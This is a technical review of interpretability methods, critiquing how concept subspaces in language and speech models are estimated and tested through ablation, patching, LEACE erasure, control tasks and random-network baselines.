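Only 46 of the 1,330 cells met all four criteria: a significant subspace, the strictest grade of evidence for a shape, ownership and causal activity. They come from 26 combinations of model, task, layer and concept, five of which passed in all three versions of the activations. About 32 per cent of the cells had the strictest grade, 19 per cent were "owned" and 42 per cent were causally active, so a similarly low number, about 33, would pass if the criteria were independent. Given the doubts about the ownership rule, 46 is not a good estimate of how often models use a shape.

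### What random subspaces leave open

A random subspace matches the concept subspace in rank but not in how much of the activation variance it holds. Nine random directions out of 4,096 hold about 0.2 per cent of the variance on average. The concept subspaces must hold far more, because they preserve the order of distances between problems almost perfectly. Ablating them therefore disturbs the activations much more, and could reduce accuracy more even if the concept were irrelevant. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports the same limitation in its own control, which does not separate the effect of a particular direction from the effect of any direction that the model uses heavily. Kumar and colleagues also note the mismatch in variance. Comparing the concept subspaces with others that hold as much variance would address it.

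Most pairs of concepts share directions, so ablating the subspace for one digit also removes part of the model's representation of other concepts. A drop in accuracy therefore shows that the model relies on something in the subspace, but that may not be the concept used to find it.

Random subspaces also can't rule out an effect that the intervention itself creates. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe how this can happen. Suppose the activations for two prompts differ along a direction $v_1$ that has no effect on the output, but are the same along an orthogonal direction $v_2$ that could change it. Patching along either direction alone does nothing. Patching along $(v_1+v_2)/\sqrt2$ shifts the activation along $v_2$ by half the difference along $v_1$, which changes the output through a dormant pathway. A random direction would rarely combine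 the two this way, so the control would not reveal the problem.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the examples found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their subspaces.

The centroid method is less likely to pick out a dormant direction than methods that search for whichever direction changes the output most. If the average activation along $v_2$ is the same for every value of the concept, $v_2$ contributes nothing to the centroid matrix, and any weight the SVD gives it comes from noise.

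Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) explain in *Whose Effect Is It?* that the effect of patching the whole activation is a useful reference for the effect of patching part of it. For small changes, the effect on the output is approximately $w^\top\delta$, where $\delta$ is the change in the activation and $w$ is the gradient of the output. If $\delta=(1,1)$ and $w=(3,-1)$, patching both coordinates has an effect of 2, while patching only the first has an effect of 3, because the second coordinate contributes $-1$. In one sentiment task, patching along a trained direction moved the output of Qwen2.5 0.5B three times as far as patching the whole activation did.

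Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute most of that excess to training the direction for a large effect, which Kumar and colleagues don't do. But Kumar and colleagues give no results for patching the whole activation, so we don't know what share of the model's own effect passes through a concept's subspace.

Their patching experiment also doesn't measure the outcome that would show whether a subspace carries only one digit. For example, if they patch the subspace for the units digit from 12 × 12 = 144 into 23 × 17 = 391, and it carries only that digit, the answer should change from 391 to 394. They instead measure the logit of 144, the answer to the first problem. It could rise because the subspace also carries the hundreds and tens digits, or because every answer that ends in 4 becomes more likely. Measuring the logits of 394 and 144 separately would distinguish these explanations.

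Neither intervention tests the shape itself. Ablating a set of directions has the same effect whether or not the points within them form a ribbon. To test the shape, a researcher would have to move the activation along the fitted curve from one value to another and check whether the model's answer changes to match, as Engels and colleagues did for the days of the week.

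## How the choice of estimator changes the subspace

Kumar and colleagues ablated subspaces they built from centroids. A trained probe or a concept-erasure method can give a different subspace for the same concept, and removing that subspace can have a different effect. Naowarat and colleagues compared five estimators on activations from BERT, an older language model, and HuBERT, a speech model.

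### Five estimators

Logistic regression trains a linear probe that gives value $v$ a probability proportional to $e^{w_v^\top x+b_v}$, and its subspace is the span of the weight vectors $w_v$. Linear discriminant analysis uses the span of the leading eigenvectors of $\Sigma_W^{-1}\Sigma_B$, where $\Sigma_W$ is the average conditional covariance and $\Sigma_B$ is the between-class covariance. Centroid analysis uses the span of the centroids.

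The cross-covariance method codes the concept as one column of zeros and ones for each value, then takes the covariance of the activations with each column. If $p_v$ is the share of inputs with value $v$ and $1_v$ is that value's column, then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(x,1_v)=\mathbb{E}[x\,1_v]-\mathbb{E}[x]\,\mathbb{E}[1_v]=p_v\mu_v-p_v\bar\mu=p_v(\mu_v-\bar\mu).$$

Each covariance is therefore a centroid's deviation from the overall mean, multiplied by $p_v$. *LEACE* uses this identity in a proof. The centroid matrix in the permutation test multiplies the same deviations by $\sqrt{p_v}$, so the two methods span the same subspace. The subspaces differ only if the researcher keeps just the leading directions, because cross-covariance gives common values more weight. Naowarat and colleagues don't mention subtracting the overall mean from their centroids. Leaving the mean in would add one direction, which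 may explain why their results for the two methods differ slightly.

The LEACE method whitens first. Let $W=\Sigma^{-1/2}$ be the whitening matrix, $\Sigma_{xy}$ the matrix of cross-covariances, and $U$ an orthonormal basis for the columns of $W\Sigma_{xy}$. To erase the concept, LEACE subtracts $P(x-\bar\mu)$ from each activation, where

$$P=W^{-1}UU^\top W.$$

This projection is oblique because it measures the concept along one set of directions and removes it along another. The measuring directions, $WU$, span the same subspace as $\Sigma^{-1}\Sigma_{xy}$, which is the one used in discriminant analysis. The removal directions, $W^{-1}U$, span the same subspace as $\Sigma_{xy}$, which contains the differences between centroids.

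The earlier example of cats and happiness, with activations $z_{\text{cat}}(1,0)+z_{\text{happy}}(1,1)$, shows why both sets are useful. If the two features are independent, the cross-covariance direction for cats is $(1,0)$ and the discriminant direction is $(1,-1)$. Projecting onto $(1,-1)$ isolates $z_{\text{cat}}$, while projecting onto $(1,0)$ gives $z_{\text{cat}}+z_{\text{happy}}$. Removing $(1,0)$ deletes the cat feature, but removing $(1,-1)$ leaves $(\tfrac12 z_{\text{cat}}+z_{\text{happy}})(1,1)$, which still contains it. LEACE measures $z_{\text{cat}}$ with $(1,-1)$ and subtracts $z_{\text{cat}}(1,0)$, which leaves exactly $z_{\text{happy}}(1,1)$. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025), a study of image models, draws the same distinction between classifier weights, which approximate the direction for decoding a concept, and differences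 of means, which estimate the direction that encodes it.

### Containment and disentanglement

Naowarat and colleagues score a subspace by the accuracy of linear probes trained to predict the concept from the part of each activation inside the subspace (retention) and from the remainder (leakage). A subspace captures the concept well if retention matches the accuracy of a probe on full activations and leakage is no higher than the accuracy of always guessing the concept's most common value.

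A subspace is disentangled from another concept when it has high purity and low interference. Purity is the error rate of a probe trained to predict the other concept from inside the subspace, and interference is the error rate of a probe trained to predict it from the rest of the representation.

Their three-way data split, with separate data for estimating the subspace, training the probes and testing them, matters most when measuring leakage. A probe trained on the data used to fit LEACE would learn only to make the same guess every time, so its test accuracy would be at chance even if new activations still carried the concept. A probe trained on separate data can detect information about the concept that LEACE failed to remove.

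### Two subspaces that both retain gender

The text data are short biographies, each labelled with one of 28 professions and one of two genders. BERT turns each biography into a single vector. The table gives percentages, and the last two columns measure how the profession subspace affects gender.

| Estimator | Gender retention | Gender leakage | Profession retention | Profession leakage | Purity | Interference |
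|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 99.3 | 98.7 | 77.7 | 63.8 | 13.5 | 0.8 |
| Discriminant analysis | 99.3 | 99.0 | 76.0 | 63.0 | 26.6 | 0.8 |
| Centroids | 99.2 | 58.2 | 72.2 | 29.8 | 0.8 | 14.8 |
| Cross-covariance | 99.1 | 58.6 | 72.0 | 30.0 | 0.8 | 15.2 |
| LEACE | 99.3 | 58.6 | 76.0 | 30.0 | 26.6 | 15.1 |
| Random directions | 60.3 | 99.1 | 53.4 | 74.3 | 4.6 | 0.9 |

On full activations, probes reach 99.1 per cent accuracy for gender and 74.7 per cent for profession, compared with 53.5 and 30.0 per cent from guessing the most common value.

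LEACE has the same retention and purity as discriminant analysis, and almost the same leakage and interference as cross-covariance. This follows from the algebra, because LEACE measures along the discriminant directions and deletes the centroid directions. It scores best overall because it uses different subspaces for measuring and deleting. *LEACE* also proves that many projections erase a concept equally well, and its formula gives the one that changes the activations least on average.

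Logistic regression and cross-covariance each find a line that retains information about gender as well as the full activations do. The lines must be different, because gender can still be predicted with 98.7 per cent accuracy after one is removed, but with only 58.6 per cent accuracy after the other is removed. Naowarat and colleagues conclude that a concept's subspace may not be unique, and that findings about its geometry may hold for only one estimator. They attribute this to redundant information in the activations.

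A concept can also remain detectable after a direction is removed when there is no second copy of it, as when each activation contains only one cat vector. If happiness varied much less than the cat feature in the example above, both $(1,0)$ and $(1,-1)$ would identify cats accurately, and cats would still be easy to detect after removing $(1,-1)$. As *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out, accuracy doesn't show which direction the model uses, with or without a second copy.

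Even random subspaces can have high retention. When Naowarat and colleagues switched to versions of BERT fine-tuned to predict professions, random subspaces kept enough information to predict profession with 84.1 per cent accuracy, the same as the full activations. Removing those subspaces did not lower accuracy.

The disentanglement scores have a similar weakness for gender. A random line gets the best possible purity and interference with respect to profession, because a single number can't distinguish 28 professions and removing one direction hardly affects them. The estimated gender lines score equally well, so we learn nothing from their scores about how BERT separates the two concepts.

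However, the scores partly reflect the gender balance of professions in the biographies. A probe predicts gender with 99.2 per cent accuracy from the subspace of profession centroids. Professions differ in their share of women, so their centroids would differ along a gender direction even if BERT represented the two concepts separately. Some interference is also unavoidable. If a probe could still predict gender perfectly after erasing profession, its output would help predict profession, and the erasure would have failed.

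Erasing gender over all biographies doesn't necessarily erase it within each profession. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) calls the requirement over all biographies global and the requirement within each profession task-conditional. For example, suppose women's activations lie one unit above men's along some direction among surgeons and one unit below among nurses, and the four groups are equally large. Women and men then have the same overall mean, so LEACE removes nothing, but a probe trained only on surgeons could use that direction to detect gender.

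### Other measures and other vectors

Retention measures what a newly trained probe can find. Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, instead measured how much information about a concept reaches the model's next-word predictions. They kept the part of an activation inside the concept subspace and filled in the rest from other texts, which breaks any correlation between the two parts. For English verb number (singular or plural), keeping only the part along a line estimated with LEACE preserved 52 per cent of the information in GPT-2 and 55 per cent in Llama 2. Replacing that part and keeping the rest removed 78 per cent in GPT-2 and 76 per cent in Llama 2, so a line can hold much, but not all, of the information the model uses. They call the first score encapsulation and the second erasure. Averaged over all their concepts and models, encapsulation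 was 50 per cent and erasure 64 per cent. Their "containment" score is closer to purity, since it measures how little else the subspace carries.

Steering vectors may not be unique either. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) approximate the change in output from adding $v$ to an activation as $Jv$, where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the activation. If $Jv_0=0$, then $v$ and $v+v_0$ have the same effect under this approximation. But $J$ depends on the prompt, so the two vectors are interchangeable only if $Jv_0=0$ for every prompt.

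One set of experiments, on five traits and two models, compared a difference of means with the first principal component. The cosines between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the texts generated with them differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations on every trait. These effect sizes compare the two vectors with each other, not with unsteered text, so two vectors that barely affected the trait would also look equivalent. This is a real possibility for the pair with a cosine of −0.54, since partly opposed vectors should have partly opposed effects if the approximation holds and the shared direction matters.

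The estimator also affects the angles between concepts. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) compared mean differences with the weight vectors of trained probes for six concepts. In Qwen3 235B, one direction accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in the mean differences, apparently because every comparison involved modifying the prompt. The probe vectors had cosines of at most 0.15 with one another. The paper concludes that the probes reveal structure that is hidden in the mean differences. However, as with the noun categories, near-orthogonality is weak evidence that the model separates the concepts.

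### Phones and speakers in HuBERT

HuBERT turns a recording into a sequence of vectors, one for each short stretch of sound. Naowarat and colleagues labelled each vector with its phone (one of 39 speech sounds) and its speaker. They estimated subspaces from five hours of speech by 40 people, then trained probes on four hours of speech by 40 different people and tested them on another 100 minutes from that second group. All three sets contained the same phones.

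LEACE's guarantee didn't extend to the new data. After LEACE erased the phones, a probe still identified them with 29.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 7.8 per cent for guessing and 87.8 per cent on full activations. When it erased the speakers instead, the corresponding figures were 54.4, 2.7 and 79.9 per cent. No other method erased phones better, and only centroid analysis erased speakers better, by 0.1 points. After erasure with logistic regression, a probe still identified phones with 85.6 per cent accuracy. LEACE's guarantee held much better for gender and profession in the original BERT.

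The speaker result comes from a harder test than the guarantee was meant to cover. Forty centroids span at most 39 dimensions around their mean, and forty other people can differ along directions outside that span. When Naowarat and colleagues estimated the subspace from the same recordings used to train the probes, leakage fell to chance. With only two sets of data, they would have reported that the subspace captured speaker identity almost perfectly.

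They then estimated the subspace from 1,172 speakers. With 40 dimensions, leakage was still 39.7 per cent. Reducing leakage to 6.9 per cent took 500 of HuBERT's 768 dimensions, and this larger subspace also contained much information about phones.

| Dimensions removed | Speaker retention | Speaker leakage | Phone error inside | Phone error outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60.9 | 39.7 | 89.0 | 12.4 |
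| 200 | 73.8 | 15.4 | 73.5 | 13.2 |
| 500 | 77.4 | 6.9 | 30.2 | 17.1 |
| 700 | 79.0 | 3.7 | 13.9 | 36.6 |

At 500 dimensions, probes identified about 70 per cent of phones inside the speaker subspace and 83 per cent outside it. Phone information is therefore redundant in this model, since two complementary parts of the activation each carry most of it. Speaker identity also differs from concepts such as digits because any sample leaves out most speakers. A subspace that separates the sampled speakers perfectly may still be a poor estimate of the subspace for speaker identity in general.

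### A subspace for relations learned from examples

A language model can often infer a relation from examples in its prompt, such as countries followed by their capitals. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, used cross-covariance to look for a subspace that carries the inferred relation. They gave Llama 3 8B prompts that each contained 12 examples of one of 34 factual relations, followed by a new query, and recorded the activation at the last token after layer 30 of 32.

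Let $H$ be the matrix of these activations and $Y$ the matrix of output vectors for the first token of each correct answer. Tang and colleagues take the SVD of $\frac1n H^\top Y$ and keep the smallest number of directions whose squared singular values make up 98 per cent of the total. This gives 68 to 73 dimensions out of 4,096.

The threshold takes the place of a null distribution, but it does not test whether the result could arise by chance. Shuffling the answers among the prompts would also produce a matrix with a 98 per cent point, so the rule can never return a rank of zero. The rank also fell from 69 to about 61 as Tang and colleagues used more examples, probably because noise contributed fewer directions. They accept that there may be no exact true rank.

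To test whether the model uses the subspace, they ran each query with consistent examples (the clean run) and again with examples whose answers they had scrambled (the corrupted run). They then patched parts of the clean activation into the corrupted run. The recovery rate is the share of the accuracy gap between the two runs that a patch closes.

| Part patched | Dimensions | Accuracy | Recovery |
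|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 40.0% | 0% |
| Concept subspace | 73 | 60.5% | 78.8% |
| Complement | 4,023 | 40.0% | 0% |
| Whole activation | 4,096 | 65.5% | 98.1% |

Accuracy on the uncorrupted prompts was 66.0 per cent. In Qwen2.5 7B, a 45-dimensional subspace recovered 83.7 per cent of the gap, while patching the complement lowered accuracy from 32.5 to 21.0 per cent. In a task where the examples determined whether Llama should translate into French or Spanish, the subspace recovered only 40.5 per cent, compared with 72.0 per cent for the whole activation.

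The complement also carries some of the information. In another experiment, Tang and colleagues split the change that the examples cause in the activation into a part in the concept subspace and a part in the complement, then added each part separately to a run without examples. With the complement part, accuracy rose from 39 per cent for one example to 58 per cent for twelve. With the subspace part, it rose from 51 to about 66 per cent, and with the full prompts, from 55 to 75 per cent. If accuracy without examples was about 40 per cent, as in the main test, the complement alone supplied roughly half the benefit of twelve examples. Tang and colleagues therefore call the subspace the dominant carrier of the information, but not the only one.

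It is less clear that the subspace represents the *relation*. The matrix $Y$ contains answers, and layer 30 is two layers from the output. The centroids for 34 relations span at most 33 dimensions around their mean, so about half of the 68 to 73 directions must reflect differences between answers to the same relation. Both runs in the patching test also contain the same query, so the clean activation already favours the right answer, and patching could just copy that answer.

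Their swap experiment has the same ambiguity. It replaces the activation for one relation with that for another relation of the same entity, and counts how often the model gives the second relation's answer. This happened in 58.8 per cent of cases with the learned subspace, compared with 2.3 per cent with a random subspace and 3.3 per cent with one estimated from an unrelated task. The swap would also succeed if the subspace carried the answer instead of the relation. Patching between prompts about different entities would distinguish the two explanations. Moving the subspace's contents from a prompt about the capital of France to one about Japan should produce Tokyo if the subspace carries the relation "capital of", and Paris if it carries the answer.

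The choice between raw and whitened covariance also affects the subspace. Tang and colleagues describe their directions as equivalent to the leading directions of a linear probe's weights. But the weights of a least-squares probe are $(H^\top H)^{-1}H^\top Y$, and their span generally differs from that of the raw covariance matrix $H^\top Y$ when the researcher discards some directions or $Y$ has fewer independent columns than $H$. Tang and colleagues' theoretical result recovers the concept subspace only after multiplying by the inverse covariance, a step their experiment omits.

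### Concepts along directions of low variance

The 98 per cent rule keeps directions that covary strongly with the answers. Many methods use no labels at this stage and keep only the top principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. This works only if the concept affects those directions.

Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) report in *Concepts Whisper* that concepts tend to lie away from high-variance directions, with variance measured over the output vectors rather than the activations. For each of 27 concepts in 17 models, they took the difference between the mean final-layer activations of paired words and measured how much of its squared length lay along each principal direction of the output vectors. On average, half of the squared length lay in directions that together hold about 7 per cent of the variance.

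Every model showed this pattern when compared with a uniform baseline, under which a concept's squared length along each principal direction is proportional to the variance in that direction. This is a poor comparison because random directions show the same pattern. A random direction spreads its squared length roughly evenly over all $d$ principal directions, so about $k/d of it lies in the top $k$. Those $k$ directions hold more than $k/d$ of the variance whenever the variances are unequal.

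Concepts lay closer to the low-variance end than random directions of the same length in 13 of the 17 models. The exceptions were two Llama models, Mistral 7B and OLMoE. If the models were independent and each equally likely to fall on either side, 13 or more would fall on the low-variance side about 2 per cent of the time. But the models are not independent. Nine of the 13 are Qwen models, and among the eight models from other families, four fell on the low-variance side.

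Park and colleagues' formula for steering vectors may explain this, because it divides each component of the difference between output vectors by that component's variance. A concept whose output vectors differ mostly along high-variance directions can therefore have a steering vector concentrated along low-variance ones. In the four models where Acharya and colleagues compared the two, the differences between output vectors did tend to lie along high-variance directions.

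They warn that methods based on principal components can miss concepts. Their result doesn't establish this for the principal components of activations, because activations could vary a lot along a direction in which the output vectors vary little. Other evidence is mixed. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that principal component analysis did worse than most alternatives at detecting concepts and steering in recent benchmarks, and that it generally does worse than simple methods that use labels.

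By contrast, *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) found that difference-of-means probes did about as well on the first 64 components as on full activations. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026), 64 to 128 components held most of the linearly readable information about a model's beliefs in a prediction task. Middle layers and harder versions of the task needed more components.

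The result for difference-of-means probes may not hold for other estimators. Suppose two normally distributed groups differ by 1 along each of two uncorrelated coordinates, whose within-group variances are 100 and 1. The difference-of-means direction is $(1,1)$, and the groups are 0.2 standard deviations apart along it. Dropping the second coordinate reduces this to 0.1, so a classifier's accuracy falls from 54 to 52 per cent. Discriminant analysis gives the second coordinate a hundred times the weight of the first. It separates the groups by 1.0 standard deviation and reaches 69 per cent accuracy, which also falls to 52 per cent when the second coordinate is dropped. Researchers who truncate activations before a concept test can check for such a loss by training a probe on the discarded components, which is the leakage measure applied to the principal subspace.

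## Arbitrary labels and untrained networks as controls

Shuffling labels across individual inputs tests only whether labels and activations are independent, so an arbitrary function of the input may pass as easily as a concept does. To claim more, a researcher needs a stricter control, such as applying the method to the same network with arbitrary labels that depend on the inputs, or to an untrained network with the original labels.

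### Ten arbitrary classes

We can create arbitrary labels for the 10,000 sums of two operands from 0 to 99 by randomly splitting the 100 values of the first operand into ten classes of ten. One class might contain 4, 17, 23, 38, 41, 56, 60, 72, 85 and 99. Each sum's label is the class of its first operand, so 23 + 17 and 23 + 60 share a label.

Pick one direction in activation space and scale the activations so that their variance along it is 1. Let $f(a)$ be the average position along this direction of the 100 sums whose first operand is $a$. Suppose that the operand explains 5 per cent of the variance, which means that $f$ has a variance of 0.05. Each class mean is then the average of ten values of $f$, drawn without replacement from 100, so the variance between the classes is on average

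$$\frac{9}{99}\times0.05\approx0.0045.$$

If we shuffle the labels among the 10,000 sums instead, the variance between the classes is on average $9/9{,}999\approx0.0009$. The ratio of the two is

$$0.05\times\frac{9{,}999}{99}=0.05\times101\approx5.$$

The means of the meaningless classes therefore vary about five times as much as they would under shuffling. The threshold at the 1 per cent level is 2.4 times the shuffled average. If the values of $f$ are roughly normally distributed, about nine in ten random assignments pass.

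The calculation assumes that every operand appears equally often, that the classes are equally large, and that we chose the direction without looking at the classes. It also assumes that the 5 per cent is the share measured in these 10,000 activations. If 5 per cent is instead the operand's true share and the rest is independent noise, the noise adds some variance to the class means and the ratio is about 6. The centroid test finds the best directions in both the real and the shuffled data, so its ratio will differ somewhat, but it has the same weakness.

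The ratio depends on how many inputs share each operand, and the number of classes cancels out. Collecting more data therefore makes the problem worse. With a million prompts built from the same 100 first operands, an operand that explained only 0.05 per cent of the variance would give the same factor of five.

Under the ordinary shuffle, a grouping passes if it captures about 4 per cent of the operand's variance along the direction, even though a random grouping captures 9 per cent on average. Shuffling the classes among the 100 operands corrects for repeated operands and raises the threshold to about 21 per cent. The operand's units digit could still pass, but only if operands with the same last digit were much more alike than ten arbitrary operands.

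A concept that depends on both operands, such as the units digit of the answer, needs a different control. The researcher could give each operand a different random name from 0 to 99, renaming the two positions separately, and group the problems by the last digit of the sum of the new names. Each operand would still appear equally often in every group, but the groups would be unrelated to addition. No such control exists for the operand itself, because renaming the 100 groups doesn't change which problems are in them.

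### Control tasks and selectivity

This remedy comes from work on probes for grammar. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to read each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model built from recurrent networks. A probe might succeed because ELMo represents parts of speech, or because the probe identifies individual words and has memorized that, for example, "dog" is usually a noun.

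To tell these apart, Hewitt and Liang built a control task. They randomly assigned each distinct word one of the 45 part-of-speech tags, with probability proportional to the tag's frequency, and kept that tag for every occurrence of the word. A probe can predict these tags only by identifying the word and remembering its tag. If they had randomized the tags separately for each occurrence, no probe could have done better than guessing on new text. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

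The table gives their results in percentages, with selectivity in percentage points. The untrained network is a recurrent network with random weights that takes ELMo's trained word vectors as input.

| Activations | Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, layer 1 | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
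| ELMo, layer 1 | One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | Linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Untrained network | Linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The linear probe and the large nonlinear probe were equally accurate on the real task, but the nonlinear probe predicted random tags almost as well as real ones. Its 97.3 per cent accuracy on the real tags is therefore weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. On a harder task, predicting which other word in the sentence each word depends on grammatically, a nonlinear probe did slightly better with random rules (93.0 per cent) than with the real ones (92.3). Cutting the hidden layer to ten units helped, with almost no loss of accuracy, but dropout, the usual method of limiting a probe's complexity, did not reliably help.

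Even the linear probe predicts 71 per cent of the random tags, so an arbitrary grouping of words is largely linearly readable, just as an arbitrary grouping of operands passes the permutation test. Kumar and colleagues write that their first-stage checks follow the rationale of control tasks. However, their shuffles work on individual problems, while Hewitt and Liang stress that the randomness in a control task applies to words, not individual examples.

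There is some dispute about what selectivity measures. Hewitt and Liang say that only the probe can learn a control task, so high control accuracy reflects the probe's capacity to memorize. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this. Its method reads out properties through prompts rather than a separate classifier, and it scored 74 per cent on random tags, 20 points below its accuracy on real ones. By this measure it is the least selective of the methods compared, which contradicts the paper's other evidence. The paper concludes that the activations themselves may contain the information that a control task needs. The arithmetic example supports this view, since the activations identify the operand and so the arbitrary classes pass without any trained probe.

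*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks are unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in a control task it always has the same tag. The best strategy for the control task is to memorize each word's tag and guess the most common tag for unknown words, which would fail on ambiguous words in the real task. It is therefore hard to say what the difference between real-task and control-task accuracy measures. This is less of a problem for the digits of an operand, because the real label is also a fixed function of the operand.

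Selectivity also depends on the probe's settings, as the table shows. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations. This measure penalizes a probe that has to store an arbitrary tag for every word, and the paper reports that it works without tuning the probe.

What to randomize depends on the shortcut the researcher wants to rule out. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed. Patches from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control gives each position a single random label, which a probe can predict only by recovering the position. Another shuffles the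 real labels among activations at the same position, which preserves the success rate at each position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this within-position control, so they detect more than position. The average margin was 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, measured in the probability of ranking a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure.

### The dead salmon

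In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found places in its brain whose signal significantly predicted the emotional situation. The researchers had tested many small volumes of tissue without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

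*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmon" for a similar failure, in which a researcher analyzes a system known to lack the relevant mechanism and still gets an explanation. Its first example is a version of BERT with random weights. The study averaged the model's activations over each of 300 sentences from film reviews, then correlated the principal components of these averages with whether the review was positive. Some correlations had p-values below 0.05, though the study acknowledges that they would probably not survive a correction for multiple tests. A probe's result is harder to dismiss, because it classified the reviews with accuracy well above chance.

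The proposed solution compares the trained network with random networks instead of with chance. It computes a statistic $T$, such as a probe's accuracy on held-out data, for the trained network, then repeats the entire method on $B$ networks with the same architecture and random weights. If $b$ of them score at least as high as the trained network, the p-value is $(b+1)/(B+1)$, the same formula as for shuffled labels. The null hypothesis is that the trained network's $T$ comes from the same distribution as the random networks'. The test limits how often dead salmon artefacts occur but doesn't rule them out, since one random network in twenty would still pass at the 5 per cent level. The study's claim that no such artefact can remain when all the weights are random is therefore too strong.

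It applies the test to three probing tasks, with 100 random networks for each. In the sentiment task, linear probes were used to classify 1,000 film-review sentences from the activations of each BERT layer. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but at no layer did they do significantly better than probes on the random networks.

Training may still have taught BERT something about sentiment. Its advantage over random networks grew in the later layers, and the test may have lacked the power to detect it. Each probe was trained on about 900 sentences with 768 dimensions, so its accuracy was probably very noisy.

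In the second task, probes predicted parts of speech for the words of 500 sentences. Accuracy was highest in BERT's middle layers, as earlier studies had found, and only those layers remained significantly more accurate than the random networks. The effects were also much smaller when measured against the random networks than against a baseline that always guesses the most common tag. With only 100 random networks, no layer could have passed a Bonferroni correction for BERT's 12 layers, which requires at least 239 networks.

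For the third task, the study repeated an earlier experiment on whether language models represent geography. It averaged the activations of Pythia 160M over the tokens of each place name and trained linear regressions to predict latitude and longitude. The random networks kept the trained input vectors for tokens and had random weights only in the layers above. The input vectors alone predicted location with an $R^2$ of about 0.45, roughly 100 standard deviations above guessing. Random layers reduced this to about 0.38 by the end of the network, while trained layers did slightly better than random ones. In the final layers, the trained model's score was about 25 standard deviations above those of the random networks.

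The geographical finding still holds, but most of what a probe recovers is already present in the input to the first layer. The numbers 100 and 25 can't be compared as effect sizes, because each is a difference divided by the standard deviation of its own baseline. If random networks all give nearly the same $R^2$, even a small improvement over them is many standard deviations.

### Information that survives random weights

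One could object that the comparison with the salmon is unfair, because a dead brain holds no information about photographs, while the activations of a random network are functions of its input and usually preserve much of it. A random BERT gives "awful" and "excellent" different vectors. Averaging the vectors over a sentence produces something close to a random projection of its word counts, so a linear probe that learns which words signal a good review has found real information about sentiment in the activations.

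*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* largely accepts this. It says that the BERT layers that failed the part-of-speech test do contain information about parts of speech, much of which is linearly available in the input vectors and survives layers with random weights. It objects that the test should measure how much the trained model adds, whereas comparing a probe with guessing mixes up what the model computes with what was already in the input.

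That answer is right for claims about learning, but a claim of linear representation isn't necessarily about learning. Lee and colleagues' definition requires a linear map that predicts the concept with a small average loss, wherever the information came from. If such a map exists for a random network, the concept is linearly represented in that network. A concept can therefore fail the random-network test and still be linearly represented. Failing the test does undermine the further inference, which many papers leave implicit, that the model learned to represent the concept because it is useful.

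Comparisons between trained and untrained networks vary greatly with the input and the method. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) used 32,054 molecules to probe a molecule-generating network for chemical properties. An untrained copy scored within 0.036 of the trained network on every property. On drug-likeness, the main property, the scores were 0.581 and 0.586, and on molecular size and weight the untrained copy scored slightly higher. The network's input already describes each atom's surroundings in detail, so training could add little information about these properties.

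*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) found a much clearer difference between trained and random networks when it looked for features in individual coordinates of the activations. The average score, where 0.5 is chance, was 0.80 in a trained Qwen model and 0.61 in a random one. In Gemma it was 0.76 against 0.60, and in Mistral 0.84 against 0.68. None of 175 features reached the threshold of 0.75 in the random Qwen and Gemma models, though 11 did in the random Mistral. The paper attributes the remaining signal in the random models to similarities between input vectors that persist through the random layers. With only one random network per model, the p-value could not fall below 0.5, but the gaps are large.

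"Random weights" can also mean several things. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared Pythia models at initialization, before any training, with models whose trained weights they had replaced with noise of the same mean and variance. On several measures, the models with matched noise were closer to the trained model than the models at initialization were. They suggest that this is due to the size of the weights, which training can change a lot. A trained model could therefore beat its own initialization partly because its weights have a different scale, which has little to do with any concept. They also suggest that random networks may amplify structure in their input, or even create it, rather than just preserve it.

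Comparing probe accuracy on trained and untrained networks can also understate what training adds, because a probe can reach the same accuracy on both for different reasons. In Hewitt and Liang's table, a linear probe predicts parts of speech about as well from the untrained network (96.3 per cent) as from ELMo's second layer (96.6). But the probe predicts random tags 10 points better from the untrained network, so individual words are easier to identify there. Hewitt and Liang infer that the probe on ELMo relies less on word identity and more on properties that the model has learned. They also cite Zhang and Bowman (2018), who found that trained networks clearly outperformed untrained ones when the probes had fewer training examples.

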